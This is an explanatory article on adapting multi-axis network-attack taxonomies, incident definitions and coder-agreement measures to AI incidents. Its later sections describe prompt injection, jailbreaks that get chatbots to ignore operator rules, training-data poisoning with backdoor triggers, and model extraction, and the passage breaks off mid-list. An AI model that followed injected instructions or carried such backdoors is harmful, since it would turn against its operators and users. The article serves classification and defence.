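# Can a multi-axis network-attack taxonomy classify AI incidents and attacks on deployed models?

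## Taxonomies, AI incidents and agreement between coders

An attack taxonomy is a set of defined categories, with rules for assigning cases to them, that gives security teams common terms for describing attacks on computers and networks. Some taxonomies are a single list of categories. Others classify every case on several axes, each a separate question with its own list of answers. In 2005 Simon Hansman and Ray Hunt published a four-axis taxonomy of network attacks, covering the route an attack takes, its target, the vulnerability it exploits and its effect.

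Organisations now keep records of problems with AI systems. Some of these records describe attacks on deployed models, meaning trained AI models in use together with the applications, data sources and tools connected to them. Others describe accidents that involved no attack. A researcher who wants to know whether a type of attack is becoming more common would want to combine these collections, but different groups run them under different rules.

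A scheme with several axes could make that possible only if each axis has a category for the case and two coders working separately choose the same one. Coders are the people or language models that assign the categories, and they may disagree even when an axis has a category that fits.

### One list or several axes

The difficulty of combining records predates AI incident reporting. In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, Howard and Longstaff (1998) complained that much of the security information then in circulation could not be combined or compared because each organisation used its own terms. Howard worked at Sandia National Laboratories and Longstaff at Carnegie Mellon University, home of the CERT Coordination Center, a response team that the US defence research agency set up after the Internet Worm of 1988.

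Most of the earlier taxonomies they reviewed were lists. One of the better ones, from William Cheswick and Steven Bellovin's textbook on firewalls, has seven categories: stealing passwords, social engineering, bugs and backdoors, authentication failures, protocol failures, information leakage, and denial of service.

For example, an employee receives an email that appears to come from the IT department and replies with a password, which the sender uses to log in to the employee's mailbox. On the list of seven, this is both "stealing passwords", since the attacker obtained someone else's password, and "social engineering", since the attacker talked the employee into giving it away. One coder will pick the first category and another the second, without either making a mistake.

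Howard and Longstaff's scheme breaks an attack into five steps, so each case gets five labels: the tool the attacker uses, the vulnerability it exploits, the action the attacker performs, the target of that action, and the unauthorised result.

| Question | Label for the phished password |
|---|---|
| Tool | Information exchange, the category that includes social engineering |
| Vulnerability | Design, or perhaps configuration |
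| Action | Authenticate |
| Target | Account |
| Unauthorised result | Increased access |

A coder no longer has to choose between recording the theft of the password and recording the deception. If the attacker goes on to read the mail, that is a second action (read) on a second target (data) with a second result (disclosure of information), so it gets its own row. The scheme is also compact. Its five columns contain 34 categories, which yield 9,240 combinations, although many make no practical sense. A single list would need a separate entry for every combination worth naming, and Howard and Longstaff cite one list that had reached 96 terms.

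The vulnerability column is harder to code consistently. If the mail system accepts only a password, a coder may call that a design flaw. If the system offered a second check at login and the administrator had left it switched off, the flaw is one of configuration. A coder working from a short news report will often not know which it was, so two careful coders may fill in the column differently even though it can describe the case.

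### Attack, vulnerability, incident and near miss

Howard and Longstaff distinguish between attacks, vulnerabilities and incidents, which everyday speech conflates. An attack is a series of steps that an attacker takes to achieve an unauthorised result, meaning one that the system's owner or administrator has not approved. Intent is part of the definition, so an accident is never an attack. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that allows unauthorised action. It can go unnoticed and unexploited for years, and many attacks can exploit the same one. An incident is a group of attacks linked by who carried them out, how, where, when and for what purpose.

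The word "incident" has a different meaning in writing about AI. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm, and there need not be an attacker. Broader definitions also include near misses, which are events that could readily have ended in harm but did not.

A July 2025 attack on Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers, illustrates these terms. An attacker with an access token put malicious code into the public repository for the assistant's extension to a popular code editor, and the code went out automatically with an official release. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1158*, the inserted commands could have wiped users' local files and possibly affected their cloud resources. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, inspected the code and found that a syntax error had stopped it from working, so it changed nothing in any customer's environment.

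The attack is the series of steps the attacker took, from using the token to releasing the poisoned version. The vulnerability has a separate record in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of software flaws. *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reproduces that entry, which concerns version 1.84.0 of the extension and advises users to remove it. The entry would be the same if the code had never reached any users. For the users, the event was a near miss, and whether it was also an AI incident depends on the definition used.

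### Two definitions of an AI incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, ties the term to harm that has happened. Under the definitions in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI incident is an event, or a series of them, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to at least one of four kinds of harm:

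- injury or other damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, but has not, is an AI hazard.

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive maintained by human editors, has a lower threshold for inclusion. Its current rules, set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), define an incident as an event in which an AI system is implicated in "alleged harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment. "Alleged" means that the editors record what public sources report without ruling on whether it is true, and "near harm" covers events in which no harm occurred.

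The Amazon Q case is an incident only under the second definition, and AIID lists it as one. Under the OECD's wording it is a hazard, because no user lost files. Counting the tampering with Amazon's code as harm to property would make it an incident under that wording too, but then almost any break-in would qualify.

Under the AIID rules, an event is near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage; a built-in safeguard that worked as designed does not usually count. In Atherton and McGregor's examples, a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power is near harm, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually is not. The classification of the Amazon Q case therefore depends on what prevented the damage. AWS credited a syntax error, the attacker's own mistake, but the summary in the OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands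 into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025) credits "safeguards". A coder who had read only that summary would have reason to leave the case out.

AIID files potential harm of a more general kind as an "issue". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced this second tier in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, after reports that did not meet the criteria for incidents had piled up in the review queue. They modelled it on the CVE system's distinction between a known weakness and an actual exposure. A research paper that demonstrates an attack on a type of model is therefore normally an issue. This matters for the study of attacks because much of what researchers know about attacking AI models comes from such demonstrations.

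Other definitions also differ on whether an incident requires realised harm. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that "did or could have caused harm". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find that most policy definitions require realised harm, and they list the border between an incident and a near miss as an unsolved problem. Laws that require companies to report incidents also draw this border in different places. A pooled dataset can accommodate these differences if every record has a field for whether the harm was realised, near or merely possible. Without that field, a collection that includes near misses will appear to show more danger than one that excludes them, even if both monitored the same events.

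### What makes a taxonomy good

Howard and Longstaff, drawing on a 1994 textbook by Edward Amoroso, judged taxonomies by six tests. Categories should be mutually exclusive, so that no case fits more than one, and exhaustive, so that every possible case fits somewhere. They should be unambiguous, with precise definitions, and repeatable, so that coding the cases again gives the same result whoever does it. They should also be logical and intuitive enough to be accepted, and useful for learning about the field. Howard and Longstaff did not expect any taxonomy to pass all six tests, especially with data as imprecise as security reports tend to be.

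A shared dataset depends most on repeatability, because failures of the other tests tend to be easier to see. Cases that fit no category collect under "other", where anyone can count them. Coders notice overlaps when they have to choose between two categories, and a rule can then settle the choice. For example, Howard and Longstaff's tool categories overlap because a toolkit contains scripts, so they always code the most elaborate tool the attacker used. Poor repeatability can't be seen in the pooled data. If one organisation's coders record doubtful cases as attacks and another's record them as failures, the combined figures will show a difference between the organisations that comes only from their coders' habits. Clear definitions help to prevent this, but agreement between coders has to be measured to find out whether they have worked.

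A taxonomy can also be made more repeatable by making it less useful. A taxonomy with one category is perfectly repeatable but distinguishes nothing. Howard and Longstaff looked at schemes that sort attacks only by result, into corruption, leakage and denial of service. Many attacks fit neatly into one of the three, but the reader learns little from the classification. Sidhu and colleagues raise the same worry about AI, asking whether incident categories can be both exclusive and exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative.

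Human coders find even simple distinctions hard. Annotators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied an early harm taxonomy to records in the AI Incident Database (AIID), classifying, among other things, whether harm had occurred or had been narrowly avoided. The AIID site lists 41 incidents with harm, 15 near misses and 44 unclear or unknown. For the later edition, two annotators classify each incident independently and colleagues review the result (AIID, *CSETv1_Annotator-1*). Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that repeated work on definitions, examples and procedure reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal backgrounds.

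Language models also vary in how they label the same event. The OECD's monitor uses them to label every news article as incident, hazard or unrelated, and gives each event the most common label among its articles. In December 2025 several outlets reported that a woman had found a man hiding in the boot of a driverless Waymo taxi. In the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Lead to Safety Incidents and Regulatory Scrutiny* (2025), the same definitions led to the label "hazard" for one article about this, on the ground that no harm had occurred, and "incident" for others, on the ground that the car had failed to detect the man.

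### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure is the share of cases on which two coders agree. It flatters them, because two people who assigned labels at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed share of agreement, and Pe is the share expected by chance. Kappa divides the coders' agreement beyond chance (Po − Pe) by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance (1 − Pe). It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

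Suppose two coders sort 100 cases into "attack" or "failure". They agree on 40 attacks and 30 failures. The first coder labels 15 of the remaining cases "attack" and the second labels them "failure". They disagree in the opposite direction on the last 15.

| | Coder B: attack | Coder B: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: attack | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Coder A: failure | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

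The two coders agree on 70 cases out of 100, so observed agreement (Po) is 0.70. Each uses "attack" 55 times and "failure" 45 times. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would choose "attack" in 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 of cases and "failure" in 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, so agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 0.505. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.195 / 0.495, or 0.39. The coders' agreement is therefore about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect, a much weaker result than the raw 70 per cent suggests.

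Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the same two coders agree on 65 attacks and only 5 failures, and their 30 disagreements are again split evenly, Po is still 0.70. But each coder now labels 80 of the 100 cases "attack", so chance agreement rises to 0.68 and kappa drops to 0.06. When one category dominates a collection, kappa can therefore be very low even though percent agreement is respectable. Readers need both figures, preferably with the table of counts used to calculate them.

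When categories are ordered, such as minor, serious and critical harm, weighted kappa counts a disagreement between neighbouring categories as smaller than one between the extremes. The analyst chooses the weights for these disagreements, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret without them.

No version of kappa can establish that labels are correct, because coders may share a misreading. Texas officials reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times (*Incident 1300* in the AI Incident Database). The OECD's monitor repeatedly labels articles about these events "incident". One machine-written explanation states that there were no injuries and then cites "realized harm potential". Others treat the breach of traffic law as the harm, though the legal breaches in the OECD's definition concern fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. The labels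 are consistent but hard to reconcile with that definition. Catching this kind of error requires checking the labels against the written definition or against cases that experts have already settled.

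## The four dimensions of Hansman and Hunt's taxonomy

Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) receive reports of attacks every day, sort them and publish warnings. Hansman and Hunt (2005) proposed a common classification in *A taxonomy of network and computer attacks* so that these teams could describe attacks in consistent language and communicate more effectively. Onik, Al-Zaben and colleagues (2018) complained in *A Novel Approach for Network Attack Classification Based on Sequential Questions* that organisations still collected attack data under their own classifications, which nobody else could reuse.

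The scheme first appeared in Hansman's (2003) thesis at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, *A Taxonomy of Network and Computer Attack Methodologies*. Hansman based the categories on a survey of attacks ranging from smashing a computer with a sledgehammer to flooding it with traffic from many machines. The scheme also took some categories from John Howard's earlier taxonomy and was influenced by Daniel Lough's, which served as an example of what a response team could not use.

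### Howard's chain from attacker to objective

Howard (1997), in *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995*, classified 4,299 incidents from the records of the CERT Coordination Center. Until then, Howard wrote, knowledge of security problems on the Internet was limited and mostly anecdotal. Having all the records in one scheme allowed Howard to estimate that a typical Internet domain was involved in no more than about one incident a year, and a typical host computer in about one every 45 years. Incidents were generally becoming rarer relative to the size of the Internet, except for denial-of-service attacks, which make a system or service unavailable to its users.

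These estimates depended on an estimate of the share of incidents that were never reported to the center. Howard estimated that a severe incident had a 96 to 100 per cent chance of being reported, and that one merely above average in duration and number of sites had about a 1 in 2.6 chance. Researchers who pool records of AI incidents would face the same problem of unreported cases.

Howard's taxonomy follows an attack from the person who starts it to that person's purpose. *Hyökkäysten taksonomia* ("Taxonomy of attacks"), a Finnish university's course page, sets out the chain in five stages:

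| Stage | Categories |
|---|---|
| Attackers | Hackers, spies, terrorists, corporate raiders, professional criminals, vandals |
| Tools | User command, script or program, autonomous agent, toolkit, distributed tool, data tap |
| Access | A vulnerability in implementation, design or configuration, which leads to unauthorised access or use of processes, and through them of files or data in transit |
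| Results | Corruption of information, disclosure of information, theft of service, denial of service |
| Objectives | Challenge or status, political gain, financial gain, damage |

A year later, Howard and Longstaff published the five-step version applied above to a phished password. They split the access stage into vulnerability, action and target, and used attackers and objectives to describe the incident as a whole.

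Hansman and Hunt reuse the three kinds of vulnerability. A design vulnerability is a flaw in the plan, so even a faithful implementation has it. An implementation vulnerability is a mistake programmers make in carrying out a sound plan. A configuration vulnerability arises when someone sets up a sound product badly, for example by leaving a default password in place.

Hansman and Hunt's scheme has no axis for attackers or objectives, although Howard's has both. The omission suits a response team that has to warn the public about a new worm, because the team seldom knows who wrote it or why, and the advice to users would usually be the same anyway. Without those axes, a single record can also describe a named attack such as the Slammer worm, however many computers it reached, whereas Howard classified incidents, each with its own participants.

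### Lough's four causes

Lough (2001) proposed a much more compact taxonomy in *A Taxonomy of Computer Attacks with Applications to Wireless Networks*, arguing that all computer attacks come down to four improper conditions: improper validation, exposure, randomness and deallocation. The taxonomy's name, VERDICT, is an acronym built on these words.

Simmons, Ellis and colleagues explain the four conditions in *AVOIDIT*, a later attack taxonomy from the University of Memphis. Improper validation means a system accepts data without checking or constraining it, and the category also includes failures of physical security. Improper exposure means information useful to an attacker is open to view. Improper randomness means cryptography relies on poorly chosen random values. Improper deallocation means someone failed to destroy information properly, so an attacker can recover what is left, for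 instance from a rubbish bin.

Lough's short list of causes is useful for finding weaknesses in a design. Lough applied it to the IEEE 802.11 standard for wireless networks and found numerous vulnerabilities. But according to Simmons and colleagues, Hansman and Hunt objected that the taxonomy lacks the information a CERT needs to classify attacks from day to day and issue advisories. A coder cannot use it to record whether an attack is a worm, a virus or a Trojan, which is one of the first things a network administrator would want to know.

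### The four axes and their rules

Hansman and Hunt call their axes "dimensions" and the fourth one "payload". The table gives the broadest categories on each axis and the rule for choosing among them.

| Axis | Broadest categories | How a coder chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Viruses, worms, Trojans, buffer overflows, denial of service, network attacks, password attacks, physical attacks, information gathering | The main route to the target or, if there is no clear route, the category closest to the attack's main behaviour |
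| Target | Hardware, software, network | The most specific entry possible, down to product and version; more than one if necessary |
| Vulnerability | The flaw's CVE number or, if it has none, implementation, design or configuration | Look up the flaw in the CVE catalogue first; more than one entry if necessary |
| Effect | Another attack from the vector axis, corruption of information, disclosure of information, theft of service, subversion | Whatever the attack does beyond reaching its target |

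The **attack vector** dimension has broad categories that divide into narrower ones. Viruses attach themselves to something else and are subdivided by what they infect: program files, a disk's boot record, or documents that contain macros. Worms copy themselves from computer to computer without a host file. Mass-mailing worms spread by email, and "network-aware" worms spread directly over a network. Denial-of-service attacks are divided into attacks on a single host, attacks on a network, and attacks that come from many machines at once. Attacks on a host include "resource hogs", which use up its capacity, and "crashers", which stop it.

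The nine categories describe different aspects of an attack. "Worm" describes how it spreads, "buffer overflow" describes a technique for breaking in, and "denial of service" describes what happens to the victim. A worm that breaks in through a buffer overflow and then floods the network would fit all three. The rule classifies it as a worm, since that is how the attack reaches its target. Without the rule, this axis would have the same weakness as Cheswick and Bellovin's single list. The axis's repeatability therefore depends largely on whether coders apply the rule in the same way, and the word "main" leaves them some discretion.

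To classify the **target**, a coder starts from one of the three broad categories and works down. Software, for example, leads to applications, server applications, databases and then a named product and version. The entry should identify the product under attack, not the victim's particular machine. This makes the dimension practical for advisories, because administrators can check at once whether their organisation runs that version.

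**Vulnerability.** Hansman and Hunt used CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, because a list of their own would have been endless. CVE also has an entry for the Amazon Q extension. If the flaw an attack exploits has no CVE number, or nobody has identified it, the coder uses Howard's three classes instead.

The two methods differ greatly in precision. A CVE number points to one catalogue entry, so two coders who look up the same flaw should normally record the same number. The fallback has only three values, and choosing between them requires judging whether the designers, the programmers or the administrators were at fault, as with the phished password. The method also depends on when a coder classifies the attack. One working before the catalogue has an entry will write "implementation", while another working a month later will enter a number. Someone combining the two records would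 have to recognise that they describe the same flaw.

**Effect.** Corruption of information means altering or destroying data, and disclosure means revealing it. Theft of service means using a system without permission but without disrupting its legitimate users. Subversion means taking control of part of the target and using it for the attacker's own purposes.

The remaining option lets a coder enter a second attack as the effect of the first. A virus that installs a Trojan is still a virus, so the vector is "virus" and the effect is "Trojan". One record can therefore hold two attacks, but it only labels the second, with no room for the Trojan's own target, the vulnerability it exploits or the damage it does.

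### Coding the Slammer worm

Slammer is a good test because it was fast, simple and well documented. It spread in January 2003 by exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Simmons and colleagues cite measurements of 55 million scans per second, with 90 per cent of vulnerable machines compromised within ten minutes.

The flaw was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes incoming data to a block of memory without checking that it fits, so the excess overwrites whatever lies next to it. An attacker who chooses the excess carefully can make the computer run their own code. NVD's *CVE-2002-0649 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, places the flaw in the Resolution Service of SQL Server 2000. An attacker could trigger it remotely by sending data to port 1434 over UDP, a protocol that sends packets without first setting up a connection.

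Simmons and colleagues give the following classification under Hansman and Hunt's taxonomy:

| Axis | Label for Slammer |
|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network-aware worm |
| Target | MS SQL Server 2000 |
| Vulnerability | CAN-2002-0649 |
| Effect | Stack buffer overflow; denial of service by flooding with UDP packets |

The vector is straightforward. Slammer copied itself from machine to machine over the network, without email and without anyone having to open a file.

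The target is nearly as clear, although NVD lists a second affected product, Microsoft Desktop Engine 2000. A coder working from the catalogue might enter both products, while one working from news reports would probably enter only SQL Server. Both entries would be defensible, since the rule allows several targets but does not settle whether to list every product with the flaw or only the best known.

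On the vulnerability axis, "CAN" marks a candidate entry, a status that the catalogue once used for new numbers. The same flaw is now listed as CVE-2002-0649, but a program that matches records by their exact text will treat the two numbers as different flaws unless someone converts the old prefix. The entry also covers more than one overflow, including one that corrupts the heap, the memory that a program requests as it runs. The word "stack" in Slammer's record, which refers to the memory that holds the working data of active functions, therefore adds a detail that the catalogue number does not provide.

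However, that word is on the effect axis, where it fits badly. The flooding was clearly an effect, because the worm's own traffic overwhelmed networks, but the overflow was how the worm got in. Since the worm already occupies the vector axis, recording the overflow as a second attack keeps the information but blurs the line between what Slammer exploited and what it caused.

### The same worm under Howard's and Lough's schemes

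Simmons and colleagues also coded Slammer under the two older taxonomies. Their second case was a flaw in a Windows service that handles remote procedure calls (RPC), which are used to run a task on another computer. Attackers exploited this flaw in 2008, most famously with the Conficker worm.

| Taxonomy | Slammer | Windows RPC flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Lough | Improper validation; improper exposure | Improper validation; improper exposure |
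| Howard | Tool: script. Vulnerability: configuration, design. Action: probe, modify. Target: network. Result: corruption of information | Tool: script. Vulnerability: design. Action: modify. Target: process. Result: increased access |
| Hansman and Hunt | Vector: network-aware worm. Target: MS SQL Server 2000. Vulnerability: CAN-2002-0649. Effect: stack buffer overflow, UDP packet flooding | Vector: stack buffer overflow. Target: Windows Server. Vulnerability: CVE-2008-4250. Effect: corruption of information |

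Lough's labels are the same for both cases. They identify a shared weakness, which a researcher studying causes might value, but an administrator could not use them to tell a database worm from a flaw in Windows.

Howard's labels separate the cases, but Simmons and colleagues conclude that the labels provide only preliminary information. This is partly because of how they applied the scheme. They code Slammer's tool as "script", although Howard's list includes "autonomous agent", which describes a program that spreads by itself much better. They record the result as corruption of information, although denial of service is also on the list. They attribute the flaw to configuration and design, although most programmers would call a missing length check an implementation error. A different coder could plausibly have written "autonomous agent, implementation, denial of service". Howard's taxonomy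 has categories that describe Slammer well, so the problem in this example is getting coders to agree on which ones to use.

Hansman and Hunt's scheme gives the most specific record of the three, mainly because it includes the product name and the catalogue number. But "stack buffer overflow" is an effect in the record for Slammer and a vector in the record for the RPC flaw. The rules can explain the difference, since the Slammer overflow travelled inside a worm and the RPC overflow is coded without one. Still, a researcher counting attacks that use buffer overflows would have to search both axes, then look up the catalogue numbers to find attacks where the coder mentioned the overflow on neither axis.

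Simmons and colleagues also complain that Hansman and Hunt's classification of the RPC flaw leaves out the attacks that exploited it. The comparison is not quite fair, because they gave Hansman and Hunt's scheme one row, for the flaw itself, but added separate rows under their own taxonomy for Conficker and for Gimmiv.A, a Trojan that used the same flaw. A coder could do the same under Hansman and Hunt's rules, with "network-aware worm" as the vector for Conficker, "Trojan" for Gimmiv.A, and the same CVE number in both records to connect them.

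### Compound attacks and further axes

Slammer did essentially one thing, but an attack can have several steps. For example, an attacker might email a Trojan, use it to steal an administrator's password, log in to a server with that password and delete the backups. Each step has its own vector and target, and the steps exploit different weaknesses. A single record has room for the Trojan and one or two effects. The coder could list several targets and vulnerabilities, but the record would not show which vulnerability belonged to which target, or the order of the steps.

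Hansman and Hunt acknowledged the problem and left better classification of such attacks, which they called "blended", to future work. According to Simmons and colleagues, Hansman and Hunt recognised that a tree-like structure could represent the steps but thought it could become disorganised. AVOIDIT uses one anyway, linking parent and child records. Onik and colleagues also argue that once an attack can contain other attacks, entries at the ends of the branches begin to point to one another and the classification becomes hard to use.

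Applegate and Stavrou (2013) argue in *Towards a Cyber Conflict Taxonomy* that existing taxonomies could describe almost any single cyber-attack, but none could show how attacks, the people behind them and related events were connected. Their own scheme stores events and participants as separate entries with labelled links between them. It can therefore record these connections, but coders must also agree on how many events there were and which links to draw before they can compare labels.

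Adding axes to the taxonomy is easier than adding links. Applegate and Stavrou point out that Hansman and Hunt designed it to be extensible and suggested some further dimensions: damage (how much harm an attack does), cost (what it costs to recover), propagation (how the attack spreads) and defence (how to protect against it). An organisation can adopt a new axis without discarding its old records, because their labels on the original four axes remain valid.

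Damage and cost fit less well than the other two, however. Slammer used the same vector everywhere, but its cost varied between victims. A single record for the worm can hold only a total or an average, and either figure will change as more victims come forward. To record costs properly, an organisation would need a separate entry for each victim, which is closer to Howard's approach.

### What the evaluations tested

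In the abstract of Hansman's original thesis, submitted for a Bachelor of Science with Honours, the taxonomy is described as "briefly evaluated" and as working well, with a few areas that could be improved. In the 2005 paper, Hansman and Hunt added a case study in which they applied the taxonomy to a number of well-known attacks. The case study is evidence that the axes can describe such attacks, but it cannot show whether other people would have chosen the same labels, because Hansman and Hunt did the coding themselves and knew what they had meant by each category. Well-known attacks are also the easiest to code, since other researchers have already worked out how they operate.

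In a later paper, *A new approach to developing attack taxonomies for network security*, Hunt and Slay (2011) criticise many classical approaches as very general, applying to all networks and computer systems alike. They aim for an adaptable model instead of another new architecture.

In the most systematic of the later comparisons, *An Analysis of Cyber Security Attack Taxonomies* (2018), Derbyshire, Green and colleagues assessed seven attack taxonomies against criteria drawn from earlier work and applied them to past attacks on industrial control systems. They chose this approach because attackers' techniques and targets had changed so quickly that the older schemes might no longer fit. Applying a taxonomy to unfamiliar attacks tests its coverage, as a case study of famous worms does, though it is a harder test.

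No published study appears to measure how well independent coders agree when they use Hansman and Hunt's taxonomy. Such a study would not be difficult to set up. Several coders would separately classify the same attack descriptions on all four axes, and the analyst would calculate kappa for each axis. A single figure for all four would be misleading, because easy agreement on catalogue numbers could hide disagreement about vectors or effects.

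Cohen's kappa assumes that each coder gives each case exactly one label, but three of the four axes allow several. If one coder records both of Slammer's effects and another records only the flooding, they partly agree, but ordinary kappa doesn't measure partial agreement. The analyst can treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question, such as "Does this attack have flooding as an effect?", and calculate kappa for each one. For rare categories, however, kappa can be low just because most of the answers are "no". Another method gives partial credit for overlapping sets of labels, but the result then depends on how much credit the analyst gives.

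### What practitioners thought, and what their forms recorded

Potential users have been surveyed about Howard's taxonomy, but not about Hansman and Hunt's. In *An Analysis of the Computer and Network Attack Taxonomy*, a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Daigle (2001) asked whether Howard's taxonomy could give the Air Force a quantifiable and repeatable way to describe the security risks of the Internet. The Air Force had no such method, although it regarded control of information as a core part of its strategy.

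In the first of the study's two rounds, Daigle sent out a questionnaire about the 1997 version, with its chain from attackers to objectives. The second questionnaire covered the 1998 version. Daigle also collected comments from respondents who disagreed with statements about the taxonomy, along with their suggestions for improving it. Both versions were judged satisfactory overall, and respondents seemed to prefer the later one.

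This result is more relevant to acceptance, one of Howard and Longstaff's six tests of a taxonomy, than to repeatability. People can find a set of categories clear and sensible and still apply it differently to the same case.

The other half of the study is more directly relevant to pooling. In each round, Daigle compared the taxonomy's categories with the forms that response teams used to collect information. The thesis reproduces eight of these forms and checklists, from the CERT Coordination Center, the US Air Force, Army and Navy, the Department of Defense and the federal government's civilian response centre. Daigle found that the organisations explicitly collected only some of the information the taxonomy needs.

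A coder who works from such a form has to leave the remaining fields blank or guess. Blanks leave fewer records to compare, and guesses are worse because they look the same as evidence-based labels in the finished dataset. Better definitions cannot recover the missing details later, since the person who reported the attack may have forgotten them or be unavailable. Daigle therefore ended the thesis by recommending a standard form for collecting the information in the first place.

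## Attack vector: how an attack reaches a model

Hansman and Hunt's vector categories cover worms, password attacks and other ways of getting into computers and networks. An attacker who wants to misuse a deployed AI model often doesn't need to break in, because the model accepts text, images and documents from strangers in normal use. The axis therefore needs new categories for AI. It also needs a narrower definition of "vector", because some common names for attacks on models describe a route, while others describe a technique or the attacker's aim.

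### The main attacks on deployed models

The simplest attack is to alter an input so that the model misreads it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this evasion. Its examples include altered images that made a model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The alteration is often too slight for a person to notice.

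Language models are also open to prompt injection, in which the model treats text as an instruction against its operator's wishes. An operator usually sets up a model with written instructions, such as "answer only questions about our products", and the software places them before the user's message, so the model receives both as one text. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types a conflicting instruction into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts it in an email, web page or other content that the model will read while working for someone else. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes text that was meant as data.

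Poisoning means corrupting the material a system is built from or relies on. An attacker might plant false examples on websites where developers collect training data, or publish a tampered model for others to download. Some poisoned models contain a backdoor, which means they behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. The tampering often happens before deployment, but its effects usually appear in the deployed model.

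Extraction attacks use a model's answers to recover something its operator wants to keep private, such as training data, hidden instructions or the model itself. An attacker who extracts a model usually gets a working imitation rather than an exact copy, and can study it to prepare stronger attacks on the original.

| Attack | Possible routes | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Altered input | Camera, sensor, uploaded file | Change the input so that the model misreads it |
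| Direct prompt injection | Chat box, programming interface | Give the model instructions that override the operator's |
| Indirect prompt injection | Email, web page, document, output of a tool | Plant instructions where the model will read them |
| Poisoning | Training data, downloaded model, plug-in, document store | Corrupt what the system is built from or relies on |
| Extraction | Chat box, programming interface | Infer private information from the model's answers |

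A coder needs to record an attack's route and technique on separate axes, because neither can be inferred from the other. Direct prompt injection and extraction can both come through the chat box, and poisoning can take at least four routes.

### Route, technique and aim

Hansman and Hunt deliberately combined the two in their first dimension, which Hansman described as covering "the attack vector and the main behaviour of the attack". This caused little trouble in classifying the Slammer worm, because the way a worm spreads is both its main behaviour and its route.

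Even network-attack taxonomies disagree about what counts as a vector. In AVOIDIT, Simmons and colleagues define a vector as a path by which an attacker gains access to a host, but most of their vector categories are flaws, such as misconfiguration and buffer overflow. They put "worm" under operational impact. Slammer's vector is therefore "misconfiguration" and "buffer overflow" in AVOIDIT, but "network-aware worm" in the other taxonomy. Merging the two vector columns would mix different kinds of information under the same heading.

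The vocabulary of AI attacks mixes aims and techniques even more. Suppose a customer types a message that gets a shop's chatbot to ignore its rules and explain how to make a weapon. This is a jailbreak, meaning that the attacker wants output that the developer has restricted. It is also a direct prompt injection, a term for the technique. If a similar message makes the chatbot grant an undeserved refund, the route and the technique are the same, but few people would call it a jailbreak. A coder choosing between "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" in a single list faces the same problem as with "stealing passwords" and "social engineering" in the list of seven.

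"Supply chain" describes a route of attack through a component, dataset or service that the operator obtained from someone else. But *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents (AI systems that act through tools such as a browser or an email account), lists the supply chain as both a vector and a goal. A coder could record a tampered plug-in under both headings without recording what the attacker wanted to do with it.

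Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Agents of Chaos* that common terms, including prompt injection, poisoning, backdoor and supply-chain attack, conflate the carrier of an attack with its mechanism and its effect, and that this makes studies hard to compare.

One solution is to classify an attack's vector separately from its objective. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025), a security test of the language models inside agents, does this with two vectors and six categories of objective. An attack is direct if the attacker passes it straight to the model and the model treats the attacker as its user. It is indirect if the attacker places it in text that the model processes, such as a website or a tool description. A jailbreak has the objective "content policy bypass" whether it is direct or indirect.

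The distinction between direct and indirect attacks is probably easier to code than most vector lists. One borderline case is an employee who copies a suspicious email into a chatbot and asks what it means. This could be coded as indirect, because the email's author did not pass anything to the model, or as direct, because the text arrives in the user's own message. A codebook would need a rule for such cases, and the simplest would be to go by who wrote the instruction and whether that person was using the model.

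### NIST's taxonomy and its forerunner

Researchers were separating some of these questions long before chatbots. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, considered systems such as spam filters and intrusion detectors, which learn from examples to distinguish harmful traffic from normal traffic. They classified attacks on such systems along three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack changes what the system learns by tampering with its training data. An exploratory attack leaves the training alone and, for example, probes the finished system.
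- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one particular input or a few. An indiscriminate attack has a looser goal, such as getting any harmful traffic accepted.
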